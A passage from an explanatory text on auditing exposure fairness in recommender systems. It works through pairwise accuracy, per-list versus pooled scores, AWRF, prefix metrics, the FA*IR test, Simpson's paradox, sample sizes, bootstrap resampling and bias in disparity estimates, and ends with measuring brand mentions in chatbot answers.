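Overall accuracy can hide a pattern of errors, so Beutel and colleagues measure accuracy separately for pairs of items from the same group and pairs from different groups. Suppose a model ranks six items A2, A3, B1, A1, B2, B3 for one user, who clicks on A1. It ranks them A1, A2, A3, B1, B2, B3 for another user, who clicks on B1. Each clicked item outranks two of the other five, but A1 outranks two of the three B items, while B1 outranks none of the A items. Only the comparison across groups shows that the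 model ranked every A item above the one the second user wanted.

This approach also detects faults that checks on individual predictions miss. If users click on 60% of group A's items and 40% of group B's, a model that predicts 0.6 for every A item and 0.4 for every B item is correct on average for each group, with an average squared error of 0.24 for both. But it ranks every A item above every B item, so a list of three will contain only A items whenever A has at least three candidates.

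In their production test, Beutel and colleagues studied a sensitive group that made up about 0.2% of items. They found a significant gap in accuracy across groups and narrowed it by adding a penalty during training. The penalty applied when the model identified the clicked item more reliably for one group than the other. They did not publish the absolute figures. The penalty needs group labels only for the training pairs, which mattered because the company knew the group of only a small percentage of items.

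Suppose a model ranks twelve candidates, six from each group, by score and recommends the top three. Pairwise accuracy counts misordering the tenth and eleventh candidates as much as misordering the third and fourth, although only the latter affects the list of three.

| Rank | Group | Chance that the user wants each item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | A | 80% |
| 4 to 9 | B | 50% |
| 10 to 12 | A | 20% |

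Suppose the user clicks only when they want exactly one of the two items in a pair. If a B item is paired with one of the top three A items, the user wants only the A item 40% of the time and only the B item 10% of the time. If it is paired with one of the bottom three A items, these figures are reversed. A clicked item therefore outranks the unclicked item from the other group 80% of the time, whether the clicked item is from A or B, so the model passes the test across groups. All three visible places still go to A, even though both groups have the same total relevance.

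Comparing pairs within each group would indicate a possible problem in this case, because the model's accuracy is 84% for A and 50% for B. But if the scores were random and users were equally likely to want any candidate, the same order would pass every version of the test, because accuracy would be 50% throughout.

B's items may have identical scores because the model has less information about them and can't tell the good ones from the bad. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) examines groups that differ in this way. In one of its examples, both groups have the same expected number of relevant candidates, but an existing algorithm with a minimum quota for group B still shortlists far fewer relevant candidates from B, because the model is better at identifying the best candidates in the other group.

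Fabris, Silvello and colleagues observe that researchers have done little clear work on the ethical basis of pairwise fairness. The measure tests whether a model ranks items from each group equally accurately. This is a reasonable requirement for a ranking model, but it differs from requiring that each group get its due exposure. The measure also assumes that the candidate set is fair, so in the shop's two-stage example it would not detect that the first stage passes on B's items half as often as A's.

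The experiment is also harder to run on short lists, because two random candidates take up two thirds of a list of three and don't fit in a list of one. Studying rare groups takes many lists with random pairs. If a group makes up 0.2% of both the catalogue and the candidates, only about one random pair in 250 includes an item from that group, and most of those pairs get no clicks.

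## Scoring each list or the whole system

An auditor can combine 1,000 lists in two ways. One is to pool all the placements and compare B's overall share with its target. The other is to score each list separately and average the 1,000 scores. For lists of equal length, with every position counted equally, the two results are:

pooled gap = |average of B's share of each list − target share|

per-list score = average of |B's share of each list − target share|

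The formulas differ only in whether the auditor drops the plus or minus sign before or after averaging. A list with too many B items offsets a list with too few in the pooled gap, but both count as errors in the per-list score.

### The whole-number problem

No list of three items can match B's 20% share of the catalogue exactly. A list misses by 20 percentage points if it has no B item and by 13 if it has one. The table applies both calculations to five versions of the shop, assuming in the first two versions that no list has more than one B item.

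| System | Lists without B | B's placement share | Pooled gap | Per-list score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop's actual lists | 550 | 15% | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Exactly proportional | 400 | 20% | 0 | 0.16 |
| One B item in every list | 0 | 33% | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Three items drawn at random | 508 | 20% | 0 | 0.20 |
| B never shown | 1,000 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The shop's per-list score is 0.55 × 0.20 + 0.45 × 0.13, or 0.17. Giving B its exact share barely improves the score. The system that puts a B item in every list scores best, although it gives B two thirds more placements than its target. Drawing items at random, which favours nobody, scores 0.203 before rounding, slightly worse than excluding B completely.

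A per-list score is lowest when each list holds the whole number of B items closest to the target. Whether the target rounds up or down depends on the length of the list.

| List length | Best number of B items per list | B's resulting share | Best score | Score of a proportional system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0 | 0% | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 1 | 33% | 0.13 | 0.16 |
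| 4 | 1 | 25% | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 1 | 20% | 0 | 0 |

A platform scores best by never showing B in lists with one or two places, and by over-representing B in lists with three or four. If a group made up 10% of the catalogue, the platform would score best in a list of three by never showing it. Squaring the deviations does not change this. Keeping the sign removes the problem, because the signed deviations average to the pooled gap, here 5 points against B.

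Looking at lists one at a time can still be useful. A recruiter who fills a single vacancy from a list of three men can't choose the women on another recruiter's list. But an average deviation measures this problem badly, since it also penalises lists that have one woman. Counting lists by the number of B items they contain shows directly how many have none.

### Attention-weighted rank fairness

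Adding position weights doesn't solve the problem. Sapiezynski, Zeng and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying the Impact of User Attention on Fair Group Representation*, proposed a flexible way to score a list, which Raj and Ekstrand later named attention-weighted rank fairness, or AWRF. The auditor rescales the position weights to add up to 1, adds the weights of the positions each group holds, and measures the distance between the result and the target:

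AWRF = distance between the groups' shares of the list's exposure and their target shares

The method works with any number of groups, any attention model and uncertain labels. If there is a 70% chance that a seller is a woman, 70% of the item's weight counts towards women. Raj and Ekstrand consider AWRF the most generally useful metric for single rankings.

Under logarithmic weights, the three positions in the shop's lists receive 47%, 30% and 23% of the exposure. If the distance is the absolute difference from the 20% target, a list with a B item in third place misses by 3 points and one with a B item in first place misses by 27. A list without B misses by 20 points, so putting B first counts as a bigger error than leaving B out.

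| System | B's pooled exposure share | Average AWRF distance |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's actual lists | 12.3% | 0.143 |
| Proportional, with 200 B items in each position | 20.0% | 0.160 |
| One B item in every list, always third | 23.5% | 0.035 |

The shop, which gives B well under its target, scores better than a system that gives B exactly its target. A system that puts B last in every list scores best of all.

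A different distance changes the order. *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?* subtracts the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart two distributions are, from 1, so that 1 means perfect fairness. With logarithms to base 2, the proportional system narrowly beats the shop, at 0.943 to 0.936. Always putting B third still scores highest, at 0.999. A list that excludes B entirely still gets a high score, 0.89. The paper then multiplies AWRF by NDCG to get a single score for fairness and relevance, so a reader who sees only the product can't tell which of the two a system lacks.

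The choice of target can also make the measure useless. Sapiezynski and colleagues often had no outside figure for each group's target share, so they used the group's share of the list itself. They also suggest equal weights for very short lists, assuming people read every item. They point out that these two choices together make every short list pass. For example, a list of three items from group A gives group B 0% of the exposure, but it passes because B's target is also 0%. An auditor of short lists needs a target from outside the list, such as each group's share of the catalogue.

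Their data from a dating site support pooling lists. One account ran the same search every 15 minutes for a week and collected 672 lists of 100 profiles, which the site reshuffled each time. A White profile came first in 54% of the lists, but White profiles made up 48% of the profiles shown on average. In many individual lists, Black profiles received too much or too little attention. Combining several lists made a fair result more likely under every attention model tested, although more lists were needed under models that concentrated attention at the top. Part of this improvement follows from the choice of target, which was the share of Black profiles that the site displayed. Software guessed race from photographs. Sapiezynski and colleagues describe the exercise as a demonstration rather than an audit.

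### Prefix metrics

Yang and Stoyanovich (2016), in *Measuring Fairness in Ranked Outputs*, took another approach for long rankings of people, such as applicants for loans or college places. A prefix is the top part of a ranking, such as the top 10 or top 20. Their metrics compare each group's share of several prefixes with its share of the whole ranking, and give the shorter prefixes more weight. The simplest is the normalised discounted difference, or rND:

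rND = (1 ÷ Z) × sum over i = 10, 20, 30, … of |B's share of the top i − B's share of the whole ranking| ÷ log₂ i

Z is the largest value the sum could take, so a score of 0 means parity at every checkpoint and 1 means the greatest possible imbalance. A second version, rRD, compares the ratio of B items to A items and works only when B is a minority. A third, rKL, uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which can handle more than two groups.

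Prefix metrics have their first checkpoint at the tenth position, which a list of three never reaches. The sum and Z are therefore both zero, and the score is zero divided by zero. Raj and Ekstrand note that these metrics treat a list with fewer than ten items of known group as maximally fair. A shop that never showed B could therefore get a perfect score. Raj and Ekstrand dropped the metrics from their experiments because of missing labels and undefined cases. Applying the metrics to the shop's full ranking of 100 items would produce a number, but even the first checkpoint would include seven items that no user saw.

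An obvious repair is to check every position. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019), a paper on LinkedIn's search for job candidates, does this with a metric called NDKL, and *Evaluating Fairness in Argument Retrieval* (2021) adapts rKL to the top five in a similar way. If B's share of a prefix is s and its target is 20%, the divergence is:

KL = s × ln(s ÷ 0.2) + (1 − s) × ln((1 − s) ÷ 0.8)

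The first prefix contains one item, so its divergence is 0.22 if the item is from A and 1.61 if it is from B. NDKL averages the divergences over all prefixes, with logarithmic weights. For a list of three, NDKL is 0.22 if there is no B item, 0.18 if the only B item is second or third, and 0.83 if it is first.

The shop's NDKL averages 0.24 over 1,000 lists and the proportional system's averages 0.33, where higher is less fair. A shop that never showed B would score 0.22, better than both. The LinkedIn paper warns that NDKL doesn't indicate which group is under-represented. The problem is worse when the group's target share is a minority and the list is short, because NDKL then penalises the rare lists that rank the group first more than it penalises leaving the group out.

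*Fairness in Link Prediction Beyond Demographic Parity* (2026), a replication study, added AWRF to check whether earlier results depended on how NDKL adds up prefixes. This check is sensible for long rankings, but in lists of three with a 20% target, both scores can rate the shop's actual lists better than proportional ones, so their agreement would prove little.

### The FA\*IR test

*FA\*IR* (Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues, 2017) tests whether a group is underrepresented in a list by more than chance would explain, instead of measuring a distance. The test assumes that a fair system fills each place by an independent draw, which picks a protected item with probability p. For every prefix of the list, the auditor calculates the probability that such draws would produce as few protected items as the prefix has, or fewer. If that probability is 10% or less at any prefix, the list fails at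 the 10% level.

With a target of 20%, the chance of finding no B item in the first k places is 0.8^k. This is 0.107 for ten places, which is above 10%, and 0.086 for eleven. A list of up to ten items therefore passes even if it has no B items. The table gives the position by which the test first requires a protected item.

| Target share | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
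| First position that requires one | 22 | 11 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

A list of three can fail only if the target is above about 54%. Zehlike and colleagues give an example from the job site XING, where the top ten results for "copywriter" were six men, one woman and three more men. With a target of 40% women, the list fails at the fifth position. If the site had shown only the top three results, the list would have passed even though all three were men.

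Testing many prefixes gives a fair list many chances to fail by chance alone, so Zehlike and colleagues lower the significance level for each prefix to keep the overall error rate at 10%. This makes the test more lenient still. For short lists and small targets, such as lists of 40 or 100 with a 20% target, their procedure finds no level that gives the intended error rate.

A lenient test is reasonable here because three items give very little evidence about a system. It would be a mistake, though, to treat a pass as proof of fairness or to report that 100% of the shop's lists pass. *FairSearch* (2019), a software tool, uses the same minimum counts to reorder search results. With a 20% target at the 10% significance level, it would not need to change any list of up to ten items, even if B were missing from all of them.

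Raj and Ekstrand turn the test into a score by averaging the probabilities over all prefixes. Unlike AWRF or NDKL, this score does not penalise over-representation of the protected group. It therefore does not treat B's first places as errors, but a system that showed only B would get the best possible score.

### When pooling reverses the answer

Pooled counts avoid the whole-number problem but can mislead in another way. In a classic case, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted a larger share of male graduate applicants than female ones. Men had applied more to departments with high admission rates, and when researchers accounted for department, women had a slight advantage. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

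Prost, Packer and colleagues (2022), in *Simpson's Paradox in Recommender Fairness*, show that it also affects recommenders. They consider only the items relevant to each user and define two gaps:

per-user gap = average over users of (average exposure of that user's relevant B items − average exposure of that user's relevant A items)

aggregate gap = average exposure of relevant B items over all users − average exposure of relevant A items over all users

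The per-user gap keeps its sign for each user, so it doesn't have the whole-number problem. Suppose the shop serves its frequent customers better than its occasional ones because it knows more about them. The table counts pairs of a user and an item that suits them, and shows how often the item appeared in that user's list.

| | Relevant A items shown | Relevant B items shown |
|---|---|---|
| Frequent customers | 120 of 200 (60%) | 400 of 800 (50%) |
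| Occasional customers | 160 of 800 (20%) | 20 of 200 (10%) |
| All customers | 280 of 1,000 (28%) | 420 of 1,000 (42%) |

B is 10 points behind among both kinds of customer but 14 points ahead overall, because its items mostly suit frequent customers, for whom the recommender finds relevant items of every kind more reliably. Prost and colleagues call this factor "performance" and measure it as the average exposure of a user's relevant items minus that of the irrelevant ones.

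The other factor is competition, the number of items that suit the same user. Suppose half the shop's customers have 3 relevant items each, 2 from A and 1 from B, while the other half have 30, 10 from A and 20 from B. The recommender fills its three places with relevant items chosen at random. A relevant item then has a 100% chance of appearing for a customer with narrow tastes and a 10% chance for one with broad tastes. Over all customers, the average chance is 25% for A's relevant items and 14% for B's, a gap of 11 points, although the recommender treats both groups identically for every customer. The gap would disappear if the shop showed 30 items, so competition needs particular attention when lists are short.

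Prost and colleagues prove that the aggregate gap is the sum of two parts. For a user with a relevant items from A and b from B, where T_A and T_B are the totals over all users:

part 1 = sum over users of (1 ÷ T_A + 1 ÷ T_B) × (a × b) ÷ (a + b) × the user's gap

part 2 = sum over users of (b ÷ T_B − a ÷ T_A) × fraction of items irrelevant to the user × performance

Part 1 gives most weight to users with many relevant items from both groups, since items from A and B compete directly for their attention. Users with relevant items from only one group add nothing to it. Part 2 is nonzero when the groups' items suit different users and the recommender performs better for one set of users than the other. In the example of narrow and broad tastes, part 1 is zero and part 2 accounts for the whole gap.

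### Matching the users

Calculating the per-user gap directly requires knowing several relevant items for the same user, which platforms rarely do. To collect unbiased feedback, a platform may pick one item at random, place it high in a user's list and record whether the user clicks on it and is satisfied. This reveals at most one relevant item per request, which is enough to calculate the aggregate gap but not to compare A and B for the same user.

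Prost and colleagues instead make the two groups' users comparable. The auditor chooses some user characteristics, such as activity or country, and weights each observation so that both groups have the same mix of users:

weight = target share of this kind of user ÷ their share of the group's relevant observations

In the example of frequent and occasional customers, if the target is half of each, B's observations get a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625 for frequent customers and 0.5 ÷ 0.2 = 2.5 for occasional ones. The weighted rates are 40% for A and 30% for B, which recovers the 10-point gap against B. If there are too many characteristics to count each combination, a model can estimate the weights.

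In 160 simulations of a recommender with a known per-user gap and different levels of performance and competition, the aggregate gap was off by 4.0 percentage points on average and the matched estimate by 0.9. In a real recommender, one group's relevant items had less exposure than the other's in aggregate, but more after matching. The absolute figures were withheld, so the result shows that a reversal can happen in practice but not how large it was.

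The simulation favoured the method because the researchers could match on the same user data that determined relevance. On a real platform, the estimate corrects only for the characteristics the auditor chooses. The result also depends on the target mix if the gap differs between kinds of user. If B were 20 points behind among frequent customers and 10 points ahead among occasional ones, an even mix would put B 5 points behind overall, while a mix with 80% occasional customers would put B 4 points ahead.

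Whether to match depends on the purpose of the audit. An engineer who wants to know whether the ranking model favours A for a given customer needs the per-user gap. But a seller's income depends on all customers. If the recommender serves B's typical customers badly because it has little data on them, B's sellers lose exposure, and matching on customer activity removes that loss from the result. A platform could then use the matched figure to explain away a harm that it could fix by serving those customers better. Publishing both gaps, along with the characteristics used for matching, makes the harm harder to explain away.

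### Equal totals for different audiences

The total exposure each item gets can exactly meet its target even when different groups of users see different items. Wu, Mitra and colleagues (2022), in *Joint Multisided Exposure Fairness for Recommendation*, imagine a job site with two men, two women, two high-paid jobs and two low-paid ones. All four jobs suit all four people, and the site shows one job at a time, so each person should see each job a quarter of the time. If the men see only the high-paid jobs and the women only the low-paid ones, each job can still get a quarter of all views, and an auditor who pools the views won't detect the disparity.

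Wu and colleagues extend Diaz and colleagues' expected exposure loss to cover such cases. They define six measures, which compare actual with target exposure for individual users, groups of users or all users, and for individual items or groups of items. The measure for groups on both sides is:

group-to-group unfairness = average, over every pairing of a user group and an item group, of (average exposure − average target exposure)²

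On average, men see each high-paid job half the time and each low-paid job never, instead of seeing each job a quarter of the time. Women see the reverse. Every pairing of gender and pay level is off by 0.25, so the measure is 0.25 squared, or 0.0625. Averaging over men and women before squaring cancels the differences and gives zero.

A breakdown by user group can hide disparities too. In another version of the site, one man and one woman see only high-paid jobs, and the other man and woman see only low-paid ones. Each gender sees every job equally often, so the group-to-group measure is zero. Only the measures for individual users detect the disparity. But because of the whole-number problem, those measures are meaningful only when the auditor can average many lists for the same person or knows the probabilities behind a stochastic ranking.

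Suppose the shop has 500 customers in the north and 500 in the south, and B gets 600 placements, exactly in proportion to its share of the catalogue. If all 600 go to southern customers, B has 40% of the placements in the south and none in the north, but the pooled ratio is still 1.

This may be good service, if B sells food that only southerners buy, or a fault, if northern customers have never had the chance to try it. *Intersectional Two-sided Fairness in Recommendation* (2024) objects that exposure alone ignores preferences, so a platform could meet an exposure target by showing items to people who don't want them. It also pairs user groups with item groups, but scores how well the recommendations in each pairing match what users want. For the shop, the auditor would compare how often B's relevant items reach northern and southern customers.

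Wu and colleagues compared their six measures on film ratings from 6,040 users, using 15 recommendation models at seven levels of randomness. The measure for individual users and items generally put the systems in an order that had little in common with those from the other five. The group-to-group measure, however, ordered them much as the pooled measure for item groups did, especially when users were grouped by gender. A breakdown by gender would therefore seldom have changed which system looked fairer in that dataset, though it could still have revealed a disparity within the chosen system.

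They also trained a model to reduce unfairness between groups along with the loss for individual users and items. On two sets of film ratings, a small penalty significantly reduced this unfairness with no significant loss of recommendation quality. The films were grouped by genre, so the test shows that the method can even out which genres men and women see, but not that it would do the same for well-paid jobs.

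Each breakdown also leaves fewer placements to count. If the shop divides its customers into ten equal groups, B's 450 placements average 45 per group, with only 5 in first place. A difference of two or three first places between groups would look like a large disparity, even if it arose by chance.

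## Telling a real disparity from chance

Even a shop that favoured nobody would rarely give group B exactly 20% of the placements. Suppose the shop fills each place by a separate random draw that picks a B item 20% of the time. In 20 lists of three there are 60 places, so B gets 12 on average, but 9 or 15 would be unremarkable. This variation is sampling error. Its usual measure is the standard error, which is the typical distance between an observed share and the true one:

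standard error = √(share × (1 − share) ÷ number of placements)

If the true share is 20% and an audit covers 60 placements, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points. In about 95% of such audits, the measured share would fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true share, or between 10% and 30%.

B fails the four-fifths rule when it has less than a sixth of the placements. The table gives the chance that B fails in a proportional shop, and the chance that it passes in a shop where B's true share is 15%.

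| Lists of three | B's share in 95% of audits of the proportional shop | Proportional shop: B fails | 15% shop: B passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% to 30% | 21% | 41% |
| 100 | 15.5% to 24.5% | 6% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 18.6% to 21.4% | almost never | 0.6% |

With 20 lists, the rule is little better than a coin toss at identifying the 15% shop. Group A can also fall below four-fifths of B's rate by chance. If auditors count those cases, they will find a violation in 42% of audits of the proportional shop.

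In a large audit, a fixed threshold has the opposite fault, as it can miss a real disparity. If B had 18% of ten million independent placements, the shortfall would certainly be real, but the ratio of selection rates would be 0.88 and the shop would pass. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) criticises fixed thresholds for both faults and argues for statistical tests that account for group size.

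### How many placements an audit needs

An auditor can work out the required number in advance. If t is the target share and s is the true share, the number of independent placements needed is:

n = [(1.96 × √(t × (1 − t)) + 0.84 × √(s × (1 − s))) ÷ (t − s)]²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the shortfall (80% power). Detecting a share of 15% against a target of 20% takes about 470 placements, which means 157 lists of three, or 470 lists if the app shows one item at a time.

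Detecting a disparity takes far more placements when the group is small. A group that supplies 2% of the catalogue and gets 1.5% of the placements has the same proportional shortfall as B, but detecting it takes about 5,700 placements, or 1,900 lists of three.

A small audit can miss even total exclusion, as Zehlike and colleagues' test can on a short list. At the 5% level, an auditor needs at least 14 independent placements to establish any shortfall for B, and at least 149 for the 2% group. Ferrara calls the region below such a minimum the "no-power zone". *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025), part of the thesis, proposes a standard large-sample test for big groups and, for small groups, a Bayesian test that gives a range of plausible values.

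Confidence intervals are more useful than p-values for judging a disparity. Choi, Karumbaiah and Matayoshi (2026), in *Beyond “Biased or Not”*, recommend them because readers often take a non-significant result as evidence that no disparity exists, when the group may be too small for the test to detect one. In their simulation, a classifier that was equally accurate for two groups could look heavily biased in either direction when one group was small.

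If the shop's 3,000 placements were independent, the 95% interval for B's share would be 13.7% to 16.3%, and the interval for the ratio would be 0.64 to 0.78. B's shortfall of 150 placements would be nearly seven standard errors, far too large for chance to explain.

### When 3,000 placements count as three

Placements in a real recommender are not independent. Suppose the shop shows its three bestselling items to everyone. The 3,000 placements are then one list repeated 1,000 times. Even if group had no effect on which items sold best, B would get no placements about half the time and at least 1,000 the rest of the time. Adding more users would not make the result more informative.

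Less extreme cases are common. If the shop divides its customers into 20 segments and shows each segment its own list, its sample size is 20 lists, and B fails the four-fifths rule by chance about a fifth of the time, however many customers there are.

Uneven popularity has a similar effect even when every user gets a different list. Suppose ten of the shop's 100 items are bestsellers with 150 placements each, and the other 90 items share the remaining 1,500. If bestsellers are unrelated to group, B has two of them on average, but it has one or none 36% of the time. With one, its total is 467, close to the 450 in the shop's actual counts. The shortfall that looked like seven standard errors could therefore come from one bestseller happening to fall in A instead of B.

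Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives a formula for the effect of such repetition on an average, such as the mean rating in a film database:

variance = (ν_users × σ²_users + ν_items × σ²_items + σ²_rest) ÷ N

N is the number of observations. The three σ² terms measure how much users differ, how much items differ, and how much variation is left over. Each ν is the average number of observations that share a user, or an item, with a given observation, counting the observation itself. In a set of 100 million Netflix ratings, ν was about 646 for users and 56,200 for films. An analyst who treated the ratings as independent would in effect set both to 1 and understate the variance due to films by a factor of tens of thousands.

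In the shop, ν is 3 for users, because each user has three placements. For items, ν is 83 with the ten bestsellers and 1,000 if everyone gets the same three items. Short lists therefore create little repetition within a user, and most of the dependence comes from items.

### Resampling users, items or both

The bootstrap estimates uncertainty without a formula for the whole system. The auditor builds a new dataset by drawing at random from the original, with replacement, so some records appear several times and others not at all, and then recalculates the ratio. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the ratios serves as the interval. The choice of what to draw affects the interval more than the number of repetitions does.

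Resampling single placements assumes they are independent, which is the mistake just described. Resampling by user draws 1,000 users and keeps each user's list whole. For the shop's position counts, this gives B's total a standard error of 16 placements if no list holds more than one B item, and 25 if the B items are bunched together as much as possible. Treating placements as independent gives 20, so for lists of three the correction is small and can raise or lower the standard error.

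Resampling by item means drawing 20 items with replacement from B's 20 and 80 from A's 80, keeping all of each item's placements. In the version where B has one of the ten bestsellers, more than a third of the draws leave out that bestseller and others include it two or three times, so the interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.4 to well above 1. If sellers list several products each, the auditor should resample sellers instead of items, because products from one seller tend to succeed or fail together, and 20 items from two sellers therefore provide little more evidence than two independent observations.

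The two intervals differ because they measure different kinds of uncertainty. Resampling by user is right for questions about the current catalogue, such as whether next week's shoppers would also see little of B's present items. That matters even if one unlucky bestseller caused the disparity, because B's sellers have still lost the sales. If the auditor wants to claim that the recommender disadvantages sellers like B's, including those who join next year, resampling by provider is right. If the logs cover every list in a period, B's count of 450 out of 3,000 placements in that period has no sampling error.

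A claim about both new users and new items requires resampling both. Owen's pigeonhole bootstrap draws users and items separately and keeps every combination. If a draw includes a participant twice and an item three times, each record for that pair counts six times, as *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) illustrates. For an exposure audit, the table needs a cell for every user-item pair, with a 1 if the item appeared in the user's list and a 0 if it didn't, since absences are part of the outcome.

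The statistician Peter McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap is exactly right for data of this kind. The pigeonhole version tends to overestimate the variance, because it adds 2 to each ν in Owen's formula and triples the leftover term. This makes little difference when the ν values are large. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the approach to more than two factors, so an auditor could also resample days or search terms.

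Advice from online experiments can mislead an auditor. In *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, Bakshy and Eckles (2013) tested bootstraps on Facebook's records of adverts, search results and news stories. They simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect and counted how often each method gave a false positive. They found that resampling by user was often good enough but could fall short when a treatment affected some items differently from others.

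Their variance formula explains why. In an experiment, the same advert usually appears in both the treatment and the control condition, so its popularity largely cancels out of the comparison. In an exposure audit, each item belongs to only one group, so its popularity does not cancel out. Resampling by user may be adequate for comparing two versions of a recommender over the same catalogue, but comparing A's items with B's also requires resampling by item if the conclusion is to extend beyond those items.

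### Gaps across several groups are biased upwards

Sampling error can make one group's share too high or too low, but it tends to make summaries of disparity too high because, as with per-list scores, errors in both directions count as disparity. With 20 lists, the proportional shop's average absolute gap is 4.1 percentage points, almost as large as the 5-point gap in the shop that gives B 15%.

Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that the problem affects the usual ways of summarising many groups in one figure, including the difference or ratio between the highest and lowest rates and the average distance from the mean. For the variance between groups, they derive the size of the error. If there are K groups, and σₖ is the standard error of group k's measured rate, then:

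expected measured variance = true variance + (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σ_K²) ÷ K

Suppose an auditor divides the shop's items into ten groups and observes 50 opportunities for each group, where an opportunity is one item's chance to appear in one list. The true selection rate is 3% for every group. The sampling variance of each group's observed rate is 0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 50, or 0.00058, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 percentage points. The observed rates will therefore differ between groups by chance, even though the true rates are the same.

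Chance distorts ratios even more. Each group's expected number of placements is 1.5, and there is a 91% chance that at least one of the ten groups gets none. The ratio of the lowest rate to the highest is then zero, the worst possible result. New York City's impact ratio for hiring tools also divides by the highest rate, so it too tends to fall as the number of categories grows.

Lum and colleagues correct the variance by subtracting the average sampling variance, estimated from the data:

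corrected variance = measured variance − average of [rate × (1 − rate) ÷ group's opportunities]

If the ten groups get 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and 4 placements, the rates run from 0% to 8% and the measured variance is 0.00064, a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. Subtracting the estimated sampling variance of 0.00057 leaves 0.00007, a standard deviation of about 0.9 points. This correction is right on average but not in every sample. Lum and colleagues report zero when it gives a negative number.

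Bootstrapping this corrected estimate brings the bias back. Each resample starts from rates that already contain sampling error and adds a second round of it, so subtracting one round is no longer enough. The double-corrected estimator calculates the measured variance within each resample and subtracts the average of:

2 × rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n − rate × (1 − rate) ÷ n²

Here, the rate comes from the resample and n is the group's number of opportunities. To test the three versions, Lum and colleagues ran 1,000 simulations of a classifier's accuracy for 5,000 people in 100 groups. Accuracy was either 80% in every group or spread from 10% to 90%, and groups had either 50 people each or between 10 and 90. A 95% interval should contain the true variance 95% of the time.

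| Simulated groups | Uncorrected | Corrected once | Double-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.7% |
| Unequal sizes, equal accuracy | 0% | 0% | 99.3% |
| Equal sizes, unequal accuracy | 15.4% | 67.6% | 94.9% |
| Unequal sizes, unequal accuracy | 10.4% | 60.4% | 93.0% |

When the groups did not differ, the ordinary intervals never included the truth. An auditor using them would have reported a disparity every time.

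The correction also changed a conclusion on real data. Lum and colleagues trained a model to predict from American census records whether people earned more than $50,000, and compared its results by race and age. The smallest age group had about 15 people, or 0.1% of the test data. The uncorrected intervals indicated that the model recognised high earners more reliably in some groups than in others. The double-corrected intervals included zero, so they were consistent with no difference between groups.

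The placement rates in these tests were higher than in most recommenders. When a group has no placements, its estimated sampling variance is zero, even though its rate is the least certain. The bootstrap also gives zero, because every resample has no placements for that group. A group with no placements in 50 independent opportunities could have a true rate as high as 6%, twice the shop's average. The formulas also assume that opportunities are independent. If the same few items fill many lists, σₖ should be estimated by resampling items, and the correction will be larger.

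### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy is to observe for longer, but halving the standard error takes four times as many independent placements, and sellers in a disadvantaged group keep losing sales in the meantime. The recommender may also change during the audit, in which case the result describes a mixture of versions. More lists don't help if the uncertainty comes from having too few items. In the shop with ten bestsellers, observing ten times as many users would barely reduce the uncertainty about sellers like B's.

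Auditors who keep testing for a disparity will eventually find one by chance, even if none exists. Bakshy and Eckles calculate that four independent comparisons at the 5% level have an 18.5% chance of producing at least one false alarm. If the tests ignore dependence in the data and each one's true error rate is therefore 20%, the chance is 59%. An auditor who checks every month should fix the number of tests beforehand or use a stricter significance level for each.

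Collecting more group labels can harm the people being labelled. Choi and colleagues warn that gathering more data on marginalised groups can increase surveillance of them, and suggest using bootstrap intervals where a larger sample would intrude too much on privacy.

Merging small groups reduces sampling error, but opposite disparities can then cancel out, as happened when the 40 sellers were compared by gender and by region separately. Dropping the smallest groups is worse, because the audit then leaves those providers out entirely.

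Shrinkage keeps the groups separate but pulls each measured rate towards the overall average:

adjusted rate = overall rate + w × (group's rate − overall rate)

w = true variance ÷ (true variance + sampling variance)

In the ten-group example, the estimates of 0.00007 and 0.00057 make w about 0.11. Shrinkage lowers the highest group's rate from 8% to 3.6% and raises the rate of the two groups with no placements from 0% to 2.7%. If all ten groups really have a rate of 3%, these are much better estimates than the raw ones. But if the shop has excluded one of the groups, that group's shrunken estimate will still be close to the average. The method is therefore suitable for ranking or comparing many groups, but when the shop may have excluded a group, the raw count should appear beside the estimate.

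When a system draws its lists at random, the platform can also repeat the draw. Suppose a recommender with one place should show B 20% of the time for a given request. One draw is almost no evidence of whether it does, but 100 draws estimate the share with a standard error of 4 percentage points, and 10,000 draws with 0.4. The platform can run these draws without showing them to anyone, but it has to pay for the computing and make sure the test version behaves like the live one. Repetition reduces only the error from the random draw. It doesn't make a small group of users or sellers more representative, and it adds no information if the system always returns the same order.

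### Repeated answers from chatbots

The standard way to measure exposure in chatbots is to ask the same question repeatedly, because a chatbot usually names a few products and may name different ones the next time. Outsiders can do this, but they have no catalogue of products, so they have to define the eligible pool themselves.

In *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations*, Malthouse, Lee and colleagues (2026) built their list of brands mainly from market-share and brand-tracking data, then added brands that the models had named in trial runs. They asked six models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for up to five brands of cordless drill, hiking jacket, coffee maker, cat food or boat cruise. They repeated each request 40 times, which produced 1,200 lists. Their main measure is the fraction of lists that contain a brand, which is a selection rate for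 a single provider. A second measure, mean reciprocal rank, gives a brand 1 for first place, a half for second, a third for third, and so on, so it works like exposure with steep position weights.

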